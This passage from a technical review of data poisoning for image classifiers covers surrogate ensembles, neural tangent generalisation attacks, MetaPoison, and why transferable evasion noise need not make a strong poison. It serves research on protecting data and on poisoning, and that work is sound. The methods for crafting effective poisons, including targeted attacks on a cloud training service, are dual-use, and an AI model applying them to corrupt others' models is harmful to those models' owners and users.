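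*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) examined the same constant from the defender's side. Lowering it made each network in an ensemble harder to attack but also made the networks less diverse, which corresponds to a rise in ρ in the toy model. Attacks therefore transferred more easily between the networks, the opposite of what a simple rule to "maximise diversity" would suggest.

Researchers disagree about whether robust networks make good surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that evasion noise from adversarially trained networks transfers better than noise from ordinary ones, and attributes this to the image features each kind of network relies on. In one picture, an ordinary DenseNet-121 relied heavily on feather textures and patches of background, while the adversarially trained version used more meaningful parts.

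*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and transfer. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, took one from each tenth of the ranking and ran nine attacks from each. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. The two findings are compatible because this test compared defended models only with each other. Ten surrogates are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. Neither finding settles how a surrogate's robustness affects poisoning, and Fowl and colleagues got only weak poison from a robust surrogate.

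The best settings for an attack can depend on the surrogate too. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) proposes randomly resizing the image during the attack when the surrogate behaves like an ordinary network, but not when it behaves like a robust one. A quick test of the surrogate's gradients identified the right setting in 21 of 27 cases, and knowing how the surrogate had been trained worked equally well.

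Other work looks for noise in a flat region, where small further changes to the image barely weaken the attack. The reasoning is that an unseen model's loss may look like a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's. Such a shift can make noise fail if it works only at one exact point, but noise in a flat region should still work.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* turns this idea into a procedure. For each surrogate, the attacker finds the small change that most weakens the current noise, then improves the noise as if that change were present. Each surrogate gets its own change because a single change computed for all of them would be a weaker test. The paper also proves an upper bound on the attack's failure against the target. The bound depends mainly on the attack's failure on the surrogates, the sharpness of the region around the noise,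 the mismatch between surrogates and target, and a term that shrinks as the number of surrogates grows. A flat region alone is not enough, since the target may be a very different kind of network.

The proof is more useful for guiding design than for forecasting. With 30 surrogates and a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 colour values, the term for the number of surrogates is about 4.4 if the formula's two radii, one for the noise and one for the region tested for flatness, are equal. The loss runs only from 0 to 1, so the limit cannot be informative until this term falls below 1, which would take more than 550 surrogates.

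Experiments give flatness better support. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) combined two definitions of flatness, one based on how much the loss changes nearby and the other on how steep it becomes. It tested the combined method on ensembles made from all six pairs of four ordinary networks, averaging the two networks' logits. For every pair, the method had the highest success rate of the gradient-based attacks compared, so flatness can add to the benefit of averaging, at least in ensembles of two.

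### Elaborate methods against plain averaging

Several methods replace the plain average with a more complicated scheme. SVRE uses the kind of variance reduction that Chen and colleagues adapted for poisoning. AdaEA adjusts each surrogate's weight during the attack, and SMER attacks surrogates one at a time with learned weights. CWA searches for flat regions that the surrogates share. MBA fine-tunes each surrogate to obtain many plausible versions of its parameters, then averages the loss over a sample of them.

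Wang and colleagues compared these methods on the same four convolutional surrogates. Their published averages cover 13 models and defences, including the surrogates, which most methods fool almost every time. The last column below excludes the surrogates.

| Method | Success, all 13 (%) | Success, nine unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.8 | 52.2 |
| SVRE | 66.2 | 51.4 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 52.6 |
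| SMER | 65.3 | 51.7 |
| CWA | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| MBA | 74.1 | 63.0 |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SVRE, AdaEA and SMER come within a point of plain averaging on the unseen models, and CWA does much worse. These results hardly support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that all four methods outperform it. MBA is clearly better than plain averaging, but it still averages, and its advantage seems to come from averaging over more versions of each network.

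Yang and colleagues found one setting more favourable to the elaborate methods. With four surrogates and a momentum attack, plain averaging succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 73.2% for CWA, 73.8% for AdaEA, 79.8% for SVRE and 80.4% for SMER. When they switched to an attack that accounts for small shifts of the image, plain averaging reached 79.0%. SVRE (82.5%) and SMER (81.1%) still did better, but AdaEA (78.3%) did slightly worse and CWA (65.1%) much worse.

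More surrogates gave a larger and steadier gain. Drawing four networks at random from a pool of 20 at each step beat all four elaborate methods with either attack. It took about six minutes for 1,000 pictures, while SVRE took 37 minutes and SMER more than 90. An owner who can train or download more surrogates should probably do that before trying a more complicated way to combine them.

### When the target trains on the noise

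Nearly all of this theory assumes that the target model's weights do not depend on the noise. In Yao and colleagues' definition, the attacker can change the image, but the distribution of possible models stays fixed. In poisoning, the noise changes that distribution, so a low transferability error does not directly show how well a network trained on the perturbed images will perform on clean ones.

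The mislabelled-feature account suggests that using several surrogates improves transfer, because a victim is likely to learn patterns that many other networks use. This argument is plausible, but none of the theorems above proves it.

Demontis and colleagues tested alignment for poisoning. They added up to 125 poisoned digits to 500 clean ones and used a gradient that tracks how retraining changes the loss on clean data, instead of the pixel gradient of a fixed model. Greater alignment was still associated with stronger transfer, but the correlation was only 0.31, compared with 0.91 for evasion on the same digits. The poisoning correlation was also 0.31 on photographs of faces. Alignment alone cannot explain why poison made on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than poison made directly on the target.

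Demontis and colleagues found that smoother surrogates were usually better for evasion, but that the best surrogates for poisoning generally had about the same level of regularisation as the target. A data owner who does not know how the victim will train therefore has a reason to mix surrogates with different levels of regularisation, although the study did not test such a mixture.

Their experiments differ from the CIFAR-10 owner's problem because the surrogates were linear and kernel classifiers, and the poisoner added a limited number of points instead of perturbing every image. On the digits, poisoning raised the error of neural-network targets only from about 4% to at most 12%. Neural networks were more vulnerable on the faces, where the error of one small network doubled from 17% to 34%. The closest evidence for deep networks trained on fully perturbed data is still Chen and colleagues'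 test with 3 to 120 checkpoints, where the gains shrank with more checkpoints, as expected from the averaging argument.

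## Surrogates that model a whole training run

In adversarial poisoning, the surrogate has finished training before the poisoner computes any noise. A poisoner can instead work out how training on the noise would change a network and choose the noise accordingly. The neural tangent generalisation attack does this with a formula for very wide networks, and MetaPoison does it by training a group of surrogates on the noise for a few steps at a time.

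### A formula for a trained network

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, start from a mathematical result about networks with many units in each layer. The wider such a network is, the more closely a linear function of its weights approximates it throughout training. Its behaviour then depends on a similarity score between images, called the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

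Here ∇f(x) lists how fast the network's output on image x changes as each weight increases, measured at the random starting weights. The score is high when a weight change that raises the output on x also raises it on x′, so training on one image affects the output on the other. At infinite width, the score is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. Tsilivis and Kempe, in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), describe it as dependent on the architecture but not on the data.

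Networks with different starting weights still give different answers. At infinite width these answers follow a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs on any set of images have a joint normal distribution. After t steps of gradient descent on the squared error, the average output on a set of clean validation images is

f̄ = B A⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηtA)) Y.

The matrix A holds the similarity scores between all pairs of training images, and B holds the scores between each validation image and each training image. Y contains the training labels, η is the learning rate (the size of a training step) and I is the identity matrix.

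On the training images, the average output starts at zero and moves towards the labels Y, reaching (I − e^(−ηtA))Y after t steps. The factor BA⁻¹ then extends this output to the validation images. Each eigenvector of A is a pattern of outputs across the training set, and after t steps the networks have fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ηtλ) of it, where λ is its eigenvalue. They therefore learn the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

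An example with invented numbers shows how noise enters the formula. Suppose the training set is one cat, labelled +1, and one dog, labelled −1. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. A clean test cat has a similarity of 0.5 to the training cat and 0.2 to the dog. If ηt = 1, the networks' average output on each training picture is 63% of its label. Their average output on the test cat is 0.63 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.19, which is positive and therefore correct. Now suppose noise on the two training pictures changes the test cat's similarities to 0.3 and 0.4 but leaves A unchanged. The average output becomes 0.63 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.06, so the formula predicts, without any network being trained, that the test cat will be classified as a dog.

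### Removing the inner problem

The formula contains no weights θ, so the owner no longer has to solve for them. Yuan and Wu replace the two-level problem with

maximise over δ: L( B̂ Â⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηtÂ)) Y, Y′ ),

where Y′ holds the validation labels and the hats mark scores computed on the perturbed training images. The gradient with respect to δ passes through a matrix inverse and a matrix exponential instead of thousands of training updates. The owner then updates the noise with PGD steps, ten by default.

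This objective measures the loss on clean images after training on noisy ones, so it is closer to what the owner wants than the objective in adversarial poisoning. For the same reason, the noise is not strictly error-maximising. The noise on one image also depends on the noise on the others, because all of them enter Â. Yuan and Wu call this collaboration, and it lets many small changes add up to a large effect on the trained network.

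### An infinite ensemble with a smooth surface

Yuan and Wu argue that the noise should transfer because f̄ represents an infinite ensemble. It averages over every random initialization of one architecture, so the noise cannot depend on the quirks of a particular set of weights. They extend the argument to other architectures on the grounds that infinitely wide networks can approximate any function.

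The extension is much weaker than the original claim. A wide network may be able to represent the function a ResNet-18 learns, but training it by gradient descent won't necessarily produce that function, and the kernel changes with the architecture. The ensemble covers infinitely many random initializations of a single architecture.

They also expect the loss to vary more smoothly with the training images when the surrogate is wide, so that gradient steps find noise that still works when the victim's loss surface differs slightly. To check this, they measured curvature for fully connected networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer and convolutional networks with 16 to 512 channels. The 100 largest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix became more even as the networks widened, which they interpret as a smoother surface.

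The crafting results support this. With the convolutional surrogate and t = 8, a ResNet-18 victim scored 32.46% after one large noise step and 33.29% after ten small ones, so the first gradient already gave a good direction for the noise. With the ordinary surrogate in Fowl and colleagues' workshop paper, a single large step gave only weak poison. But Yuan and Wu did not test how varying the surrogate's width changes the damage to victims. The transfer could come from smoothness, from averaging over random starts, or from the better objective.

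They also tested one set of noise against predicted networks with 1,200 combinations of depth and starting-weight variance, and reported that it worked well. Those targets were infinitely wide, like the surrogate, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary networks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main test used real victim models and a noise budget of 8/255. The two surrogates were the infinite-width versions of a five-layer fully connected network and of a small network with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The table gives the victims' clean test accuracy, in per cent and averaged over five runs, for noise from the convolutional surrogate.

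| Victim | Clean data | t = 1 | t = 8 | t = 64 | t = 512 | t = 4,096 | t = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.92 | 34.74 | 33.29 | 34.92 | 44.75 | 52.51 | 81.45 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.71 | 43.54 | 37.79 | 40.02 | 50.17 | 59.57 | 83.16 |
| Fully connected (Erf units) | 49.57 | 28.84 | 28.81 | 29.00 | 26.51 | 25.20 | 33.50 |
| Fully connected (ReLU units) | 54.55 | 32.77 | 32.11 | 33.05 | 31.06 | 30.06 | 38.47 |

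The surrogate was far simpler than the ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 victims, yet the noise removed more than half of their accuracy. In the same tests, Feng and colleagues' method used an ordinary finite network of the same small design as its surrogate, and left the ResNet-18 at 41.10% accuracy and the DenseNet-121 at 54.99%. Both the method and the surrogate differ in this comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of the infinite ensemble.

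Adversarial poisoning does much better at the same budget, bringing standard convolutional victims close to chance accuracy, even though modeling the whole training run is the more faithful objective. Training details differ between the studies, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 20 points or more.

### Choosing the moment of attack

The setting t is the point in training at which the owner wants the noise to harm the model. An infinite t gives the strongest noise against a surrogate that trains for more than a million steps, but real victim models usually stop training much earlier to avoid overfitting. This is why the owner's results are so poor in the last column of the table. If t is too small, the formula describes a network that has barely begun to learn.

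An owner who knows the victim's architecture can use the formula to help choose t. Yuan and Wu plotted the accuracy it predicts over time and found that the predicted stopping points matched those of a real fully connected network. The choice is harder when the victim is unknown, because small values worked best against convolutional victims and large ones against fully connected victims. Yuan and Wu attribute the difference to convolutional networks learning faster from images. Judging by their results, a small t is the better choice for an owner who has to guess. Choosing 8 instead of 4,096 weakens the attack by two to four points against the fully connected victims but strengthens it by about 19 against the ResNet-18.

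As t increases, the noise also changes from simple, smooth patterns to fine-grained ones. This fits with the formula and with earlier findings that networks learn coarse patterns first.

### The cost of collaboration

With about 40,000 training images, A has about 1.6 billion entries, and the owner needs gradients through its inverse. Yuan and Wu therefore split the images into blocks and solve each block separately, ignoring the similarities between images in different blocks. With the fully connected surrogate, larger blocks made the poison much stronger:

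| Images per block | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) | DenseNet-121 accuracy (%) | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.78 | 91.14 | 5.8 seconds |
| 100 | 80.34 | 83.81 | 16.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 49.61 | 58.40 | 3.5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 39.68 | 47.36 | 34 minutes |

The times appear to be per block, since Yuan and Wu report a total of about five hours for CIFAR-10 with blocks of 4,000. Accuracy was still falling at the largest block size they tried, so larger blocks might have produced stronger noise but required more computation.

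With the kernel surrogate, perturbations computed one image at a time have almost no effect, although adversarial poisoning also treats each image separately and works well. The likely reason is that adversarial poisoning uses a frozen surrogate whose weights already reflect the whole clean dataset. The kernel surrogate has no trained weights, so with a block of one it models a network trained on a single image.

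### Two classes of ImageNet

The attack was weaker and less predictable on larger photographs. Yuan and Wu used 2,600 training pictures of two ImageNet classes, bulbuls (a family of songbirds) and jellyfish, so random guessing would score 50%. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 of the brightness range, about three times the CIFAR-10 limit.

With the convolutional surrogate, a ResNet-18 scored 76.40% at t = 1, 89.20% at t = 8, 82.80% at t = 64 and 96.40% at t = 512, compared with 99.80% on clean data. A DenseNet-121 did worst at t = 64, scoring 74.00% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points between runs. The fully connected surrogate brought the DenseNet-121 down to 72.80% at t = 1. An owner could not have known in advance which t to choose, and even the best choice left a classifier that was right nearly three times out of four. The small training set and two-class task make these results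 a poor guide to full ImageNet, on which Yuan and Wu report no results.

### Where real networks depart from the limit

Ordinary networks change their internal features as they train, while an infinitely wide network of this kind keeps the same kernel throughout training. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, conclude that the infinite-width model is not a good surrogate for a network under evasion attack. They cite Tsilivis and Kempe, who measured the angle between the best one-step attack on the infinite-width model and an attack on the real network, and found that the two directions grew less alike as training went on.

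Their own experiment supports this. They trained small networks to tell handwritten ones from sevens, then built a support vector machine from each trained network's kernel. The support vector machines were much more vulnerable than the original networks to attacks with seven PGD steps. The kernels came from trained, finite networks, so even a kernel that reflects learned features can misrepresent how the network responds to an attack.

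Both results concern noise at test time, and neither contradicts the large drops in Yuan and Wu's CIFAR-10 table. They suggest a possible explanation, not yet tested directly, for the gap between Yuan and Wu's method and adversarial poisoning. If error-maximising noise works by attaching learned features to the wrong labels, a surrogate that never learns new features may miss many of the features the noise could use.

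### The 2026 review

Hapuarachchi and Xiong reviewed the attack's record and ran their own comparisons. They still regard it as an important advance and agree with Yuan and Wu that it was the first clean-label attack of its kind against an unknown victim model, although they date it to 2018 and it appeared in 2021. Whether it was first depends on the definition. Feng and colleagues had already damaged models with unfamiliar architectures in 2019, but Yuan and Wu do not count that method because its design does not account for unknown weights.

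The review is less favourable about performance. Earlier studies disagreed about whether adversarial poisoning or the kernel attack was stronger, so Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with each kind of noise. The victim scored 55.32% with the kernel attack, 40.21% with Feng and colleagues' noise and 30.76% with error-minimising noise, but 76.56% with adversarial poisoning, far above the near-chance accuracy in other tests. Their ResNet-50 was pretrained, and they trained it for only 30 epochs at a low learning rate, so it may have kept useful features that a victim starting from random weights would not have. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about training from scratch.

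They also fitted a linear classifier to the poisoned images. It reached 99.79% training accuracy with the kernel attack's noise, compared with 76.12% for adversarial poisoning and 48.04% for clean images. The kernel attack creates a linear shortcut that remains in the final images, even though its objective doesn't explicitly include one. Hapuarachchi and Xiong consider this a weakness, because a victim can use it to detect the noise.

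They also list adversarial training, simple image transformations and a long crafting time as drawbacks. They attribute the crafting time to the use of a surrogate, but the large kernel matrices are a more likely cause. In the timings they cite, the kernel attack took 5.2 hours, while adversarial poisoning, which also used a surrogate, took about half an hour.

### Twenty-four surrogates at different stages

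*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) instead uses ordinary finite networks and simulates a short part of training. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who introduced error-minimising noise.) The attacker perturbs a small share of the training images to make the victim give one chosen test image a particular wrong label.

Let J be the training loss on the partly poisoned data and T the loss that falls as the chosen image moves towards the wrong label. From a surrogate's current weights θ₀, the attacker computes two training steps of size α:

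θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∂J(θ₀, δ)/∂θ,

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∂J(θ₁, δ)/∂θ.

Because θ₂ depends on δ through both steps, the attacker can differentiate T(θ₂) with respect to the noise δ and change it so that the next two steps push the network harder towards the wrong answer. Writing out training steps like this is called unrolling. Muñoz-González and colleagues had unrolled far more steps, between 60 and 200 for deep networks according to Huang, Geiping and colleagues.

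Noise made this way on one surrogate overfitted to that network's current weights and failed to steer newly initialized networks. Huang, Geiping and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates, the first trained for one epoch, the second for two and so on. At every update of the noise, they unrolled two training steps through each surrogate and averaged the 24 values of T. Each surrogate then trained for one more epoch on clean data, and any that reached the end of the schedule restarted from new random weights, so the noise had to work at every stage of training and from many starting points. The checkpoints in self-ensemble protection also cover different stages, but they stay frozen, with no training steps on the noise.

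Noise from a single surrogate was ineffective, and success levelled off at around 24 surrogates. Restarting the surrogates raised the success rate from 51% to 60% across 100 victims. One unrolled step was too few, but two to nine steps all gave about the same result. Huang, Geiping and colleagues suggest that longer unrolling adds numerical error and fits the noise too closely to one random start and one order of the data.

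The calculation takes 60 updates, and every poisoned image needs 5,760 forward and backward passes through the surrogates. Making 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on a graphics processor. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 and also shift the colours of the whole image slightly, so the total change could exceed the usual limit.

### What the crafting loss misses

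In one experiment, the attacker perturbed images of frogs to make a network mistake a chosen image of an aeroplane for a frog. The loss T was a margin that drops below zero when the attack succeeds. Its average over the 24 surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 updates, then levelled off above zero, so by this measure alone the attack had failed.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues also saved the noise at intervals and trained 20 new victims from scratch on each version. The victims' loss on the aeroplane kept falling through 200 updates, long after the surrogates' loss had stopped falling. The attack's success rate rose as the victims' loss fell.

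The two measurements differ because a surrogate takes only two steps on the noise before the attacker discards those steps and resumes training it on clean data. A victim trains on the noise throughout, so the noise's small effects accumulate over many steps. The attacker can therefore reliably judge the noise, or decide when to stop improving it, only by training new victims from scratch. Each check requires several complete training runs, which adds to the computation.

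### One image or all of them

With 1% of the training set perturbed, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. The older feature-collision method never succeeded when victim models trained from scratch. The poison also worked on Google's Cloud AutoML service, which hides its architecture and training routine from customers. With 0.5% of the images perturbed, more than 15% of the attacks on 20 models succeeded.

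Poisoned images crafted together still worked when only some of them were used. In one test, 500 poisoned dog images taken from a jointly crafted set of 5,000 were more effective than 500 crafted on their own. Yuan and Wu's results with larger blocks also favored crafting many images at once. The subset result is useful to anyone who cannot control which pictures a scraper collects, although it comes from attacks on a single image of a bird.

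MetaPoison left the victims' general accuracy almost unchanged unless the attacker perturbed 10% of the data, so in this form it would not protect a published collection. Huang, Geiping and colleagues also turned the method into an availability attack by replacing the single target with random batches of held-out images. With 1% or 5% of the training images perturbed, the victims' error rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that noise has too many constraints to satisfy when it must mislead a network about many images at once. An owner who perturbs every image has far more freedom, but the experiment does not cover that case.

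## Why a more transferable attack need not be a stronger poison

Noise can transfer in two ways. It can fool other networks already trained on clean images, which is an evasion attack, or it can poison networks that later train on the noisy images, making them fail on clean data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) measured both effects using the same noisy images and found that success at evasion poorly predicts strength as a poison.

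### Ten kinds of noise, measured both ways

The experiment used ten noisy copies of the CIFAR-10 training set. To measure evasion, a ResNet-18, a VGG-19, a MobileNet and a GoogLeNet were trained on clean images, and the noisy images that each one misclassified were counted. To measure poisoning, a new ResNet-18, the victim, was trained on each noisy copy for 100 epochs and tested on clean images. Final accuracy is the victim's score at the end of training, and peak accuracy is its best score at any epoch.

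| Noise | Noisy images misclassified, mean of four clean-trained networks (%) | Victim's final accuracy (%) | Victim's peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70 | 8.15 | 57.30 |
| Colour, spatial and pixel changes | 91.13 | 80.00 | 80.31 |
| Colour and spatial changes | 84.52 | 83.37 | 83.82 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.26 | 11.59 | 45.02 |
| Colour changes | 59.64 | 86.93 | 87.09 |
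| Momentum, 100 steps | 41.46 | 14.58 | 69.05 |
| Momentum, 250 steps | 38.12 | 12.36 | 70.20 |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 33.63 | 25.27 | 71.18 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 17.34 | 61.84 | 83.43 |
| One random pattern per class | 12.14 | 11.64 | 66.58 |

The colour attack applies one function to every pixel, so pixels of the same colour all change to the same new colour. The spatial attack moves parts of the image slightly, and the combined attack adds pixel noise as well. The combined attack fooled the clean-trained networks 91% of the time, about as often as 250 steps of PGD, but its victim still reached 80% accuracy. The 250-step momentum attack fooled the clean-trained networks only 38% of the time but reduced its victim's accuracy to 12%. Random noise with one pattern per class, made without any surrogate, fooled them 12% of the time and also left its victim at 12% accuracy.

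Across all ten rows, the rank correlation between the fooling rate and the victim's final accuracy is 0.02. It would be close to −1 if attacks with higher fooling rates were reliably stronger poisons.

Among the six PGD and momentum attacks alone, however, the rank correlation between how often the noise fooled other networks and the victims' final accuracy is −0.94. So among similar attacks with the same budget, the noise that fooled more networks was nearly always the stronger poison. Six attacks is a small sample, though, and the 10-step and 100-step PGD noise came from a ResNet-50 surrogate while the rest came from a ResNet-18. The benefit also levels off. PGD with 100 steps fooled networks twice as often as momentum with 250 steps, but the victims' final accuracies were within a point of each other.

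The three attacks that change colours are not bound by the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. This extra freedom makes their weakness as poisons more surprising, but it also means they are not directly comparable with attacks that keep to the limit.

### Why an image that fools networks can be safe to train on

The evasion test counts any wrong answer as a success. A network trained on clean images may misclassify a recoloured dog because it has never seen a dog in those colours. A victim that trains on recoloured dogs labelled "dog" can learn to recognise them, and the shapes it learns also help it recognise dogs in clean photographs. People often recolour training images for this reason. This explanation fits the results of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, but they did not test it.

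Adding pixel noise to the colour and spatial changes lowered the victim's accuracy by only three points, whereas 100 steps of PGD alone brought it down to 11.59%. The reason is less obvious here. Perhaps the colour and spatial changes were largely enough to fool the surrogate, so the pixel noise never had to contain strong features of another class.

Noise must be consistently linked to the label to do damage, which would explain why class-targeted noise does more damage than untargeted noise. Fowl and colleagues also found this difference at 4/255, half the usual budget. Untargeted noise left a ResNet-18 with 40.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and class-targeted noise left it with 23.79%. On ImageNet, the figures were 45.07% and 3.57%.

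Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' synthetic noise is a simpler example. In one version, every image of a class gets the same faint tint, which raises or lowers each of the three colour channels by 8/255. That allows only eight tints for ten classes, so some classes must share one. The victim's final accuracy was 74.79%. When they divided the image into four squares with separate tints, which allows 4,096 patterns, accuracy fell to 11.45%. Shared tints are probably not the whole reason, since a uniform tint may also be easy for a network to ignore.

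The victim must also depend on the pattern when it classifies new images. Autoregressive noise creates this dependence even though it hardly fools networks trained on clean data. When Liu and colleagues added randomly chosen pieces of this noise to clean test images, the victim predicted the label associated with the noise 99.52% of the time.

### Peak accuracy and early stopping

The victim trained with the 250-step PGD noise reached 57.30% accuracy at epoch 8 but ended at 8.15%. Someone using early stopping, a common practice, would test the network on separate validation images after every epoch and keep the best version. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a poison by the victim's peak accuracy.

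Which poison looks strongest depends on whether we compare final or peak accuracy. A model trained on error-minimising noise computed separately for each image finished at 32.83% accuracy, four times as high as with the PGD noise. But its accuracy never exceeded 33.77%, so this noise protects better against someone who stops training early. The four-square pattern had the lowest peak accuracy of the 25 poisons in the study, at 24.51%, but such patterns are slightly visible.

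Peak accuracy is the most that early stopping could recover, because it comes from the epoch with the highest accuracy on the test images themselves. A victim would need clean validation images to find that epoch. Five hundred would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 57% to within about two points, but someone who scrapes only protected pictures has no clean ones. Chen and colleagues held out 2,500 protected images and found that accuracy on them mostly stayed close to training accuracy, so the victim would see no reason to stop. They add that an unusually large gap between the two accuracies could be a sign of protected data.

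Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call early stopping a passive defence because people who have never heard of poisoning would use it. It is a defence only if their validation images happen to be clean. Even then, a ten-class classifier with 57% accuracy is far worse than one trained on clean data.

The early rise occurs because the victim model starts by learning real features along with the noise. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tracks the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on protected CIFAR-10 images. Training and test accuracy both rose for the first few epochs. After the third epoch, training accuracy climbed sharply while test accuracy fell.

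Dang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the early layers. They copied the early layers of a clean-trained ResNet-18 into one new network and its late layers into another, froze the copied layers, and trained the rest on protected images. The network with clean early layers did better on clean test images. They conclude that early layers that respond to the noise pass misleading signals to the later ones.

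Liu and colleagues measured when learning from the noisy images stops helping with clean ones. At each stage of training, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights on the noisy images (u) and on the clean originals (c). A small training step of size η on the noisy images changes the clean loss by about −η(c · u), so the step lowers that loss when the gradients point the same way and has almost no effect when they are perpendicular. The table shows the average cosine between u and c.

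| Epoch | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial noise, one surrogate | Chen and colleagues' noise, several checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.630 |
| 1 | −0.117 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.740 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.395 | 0.330 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −0.017 | −0.047 |

With adversarial noise, training on the poisoned images was almost the same as training on clean ones for two epochs. With error-minimising noise, training differed from clean training in the first epoch, which fits the victim's lower peak performance on clean images. Perpendicular gradients explain why the victim stops improving on clean images but not why it then gets worse. Some of the decline may occur when the cosine between the gradients is negative, as it was for both kinds of adversarial noise at epoch 7.

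### Poisons that victims learn quickly

To measure how fast a victim learns a poison, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recorded the first epoch in which the victim's training loss fell below 0.5, where it typically gives the true class a probability of about 0.6. Across their 25 poisons, those learned faster tended to lead to lower peak accuracy on clean test data. A likely reason is that once the noise predicts the labels well, too little loss remains to push the network towards real features.

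Speed matters more for the peak than for the final result. Victims trained on the four-square pattern and the fully random pattern both ended with between 11% and 12% accuracy, but their accuracy peaked at 24.51% with the first and 66.58% with the second. An owner who looked only at final accuracy would think the two patterns equally good.

The evidence for speed is a correlation across poisons that also differ in many other ways. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues acknowledge, although nearly 85% of the poisons reached it by epoch 10. A better test would change how quickly victims learn one kind of noise while keeping its other properties fixed. The PGD results do not provide such a test. The peak rose from 45.02% to 57.30% when the number of steps increased from 100 to 250, but the surrogate also changed.

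How much the noise changes the features inside a network may also predict a poison's strength. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* estimates the mutual information between a network's features for clean and for poisoned images, which is how much one set of features reveals about the other. Across nine poisons and a random-noise control, larger drops in mutual information went with larger losses of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation falls to 0.57 without the control and the paper's own method, which was designed to reduce mutual information. The drop in mutual information still predicts strength better than the fooling rate does across different kinds of noise, though the two figures come from different sets of poisons.

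### What the ensemble gains could mean

Chen and colleagues' checkpoints may have made stronger poison than a single surrogate partly for reasons other than better transfer. The ten-poison comparison shows that misclassification alone is not enough to make a poison strong. Averaging over checkpoints could also have made the noise easier to learn by removing details specific to one image or one set of weights, which would leave a more uniform pattern for each class. The early checkpoints may also favour features that networks learn early.

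Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested no ensembles, so their study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The strong correlation among their PGD and momentum attacks gives some support to transfer, since checkpoint noise is the same general kind of attack. Liu and colleagues' gradients suggest that victims do not learn checkpoint noise any sooner than noise from one surrogate. At epoch 4, the cosine was still 0.740 for checkpoint noise, compared with 0.055 for single-surrogate noise. However, they used a budget of 8/255, where the ensemble adds little. In Chen and colleagues' runs at 2/255, the methods separated clearly only after the learning rate dropped at epoch 75, so much of the gain seems to come late in training.

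A fairly easy control could separate the explanations. A researcher could stop crafting the ensemble noise early, when it fools a separate group of clean-trained networks no more often than the single-surrogate noise does. If the ensemble noise were still the stronger poison, better transfer could not be the whole explanation. The count of fooled images should include only those that the networks assign to the intended wrong class, because scattered errors do not form a consistent pattern.

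Another control would swap the noise among images of the same class. Each pattern would keep its label but sit on an image it wasn't made for, so it would probably fool fewer networks. If the ensemble's advantage remained after the swap, that would suggest its patterns are easier to learn. A reverse control would give each image its own random target class, so that the noise still fooled networks but no longer predicted the label.

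Measuring directly how easily a network learns the noise would also help. The usual linear test cannot show an improvement, because a linear classifier already perfectly classifies class-targeted noise crafted on one surrogate. Counting how many examples a small network needs to reach a given accuracy on the noise alone could show a difference.

These tests would need several victim architectures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained only ResNet-18 victims, but accuracy can vary greatly between architectures. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, noise from an attack that raises the runner-up class left a ResNet-18 at 48.40% accuracy and a GoogLeNet at 19.25%.

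## Victims that differ from the surrogates

Chen and colleagues' noise hardly worked on one victim, a VGG-16, in a CIFAR-100 test that used checkpoints of a ResNet-18 as surrogates and a budget of 2/255. The VGG-16 reached 66.73% accuracy, not far below the roughly 75% that networks reach when trained on clean images. The other four victim architectures reached between about 20% and 27%. A victim can also differ from the surrogates by starting from pretrained weights or by learning mostly without labels.

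### The VGG-16 exception

A VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, without the connections that carry features past some of the layers in a ResNet-18. The lack of these connections cannot fully explain the exception, because GoogLeNet also lacks them and the noise worked on it.

The small budget probably matters more. At 8/255, Chen and colleagues report accuracies below about 3.2% on CIFAR-100, so the exception disappears with stronger noise. A VGG network had also been the most resistant in Fowl and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test at 4/255. In the earlier example with 101 coordinates, the noise did serious damage only once it had reversed enough of the weak features. Noise of 2/255 may reverse enough of them to damage a ResNet but not a VGG, even if both networks use many of the same features.

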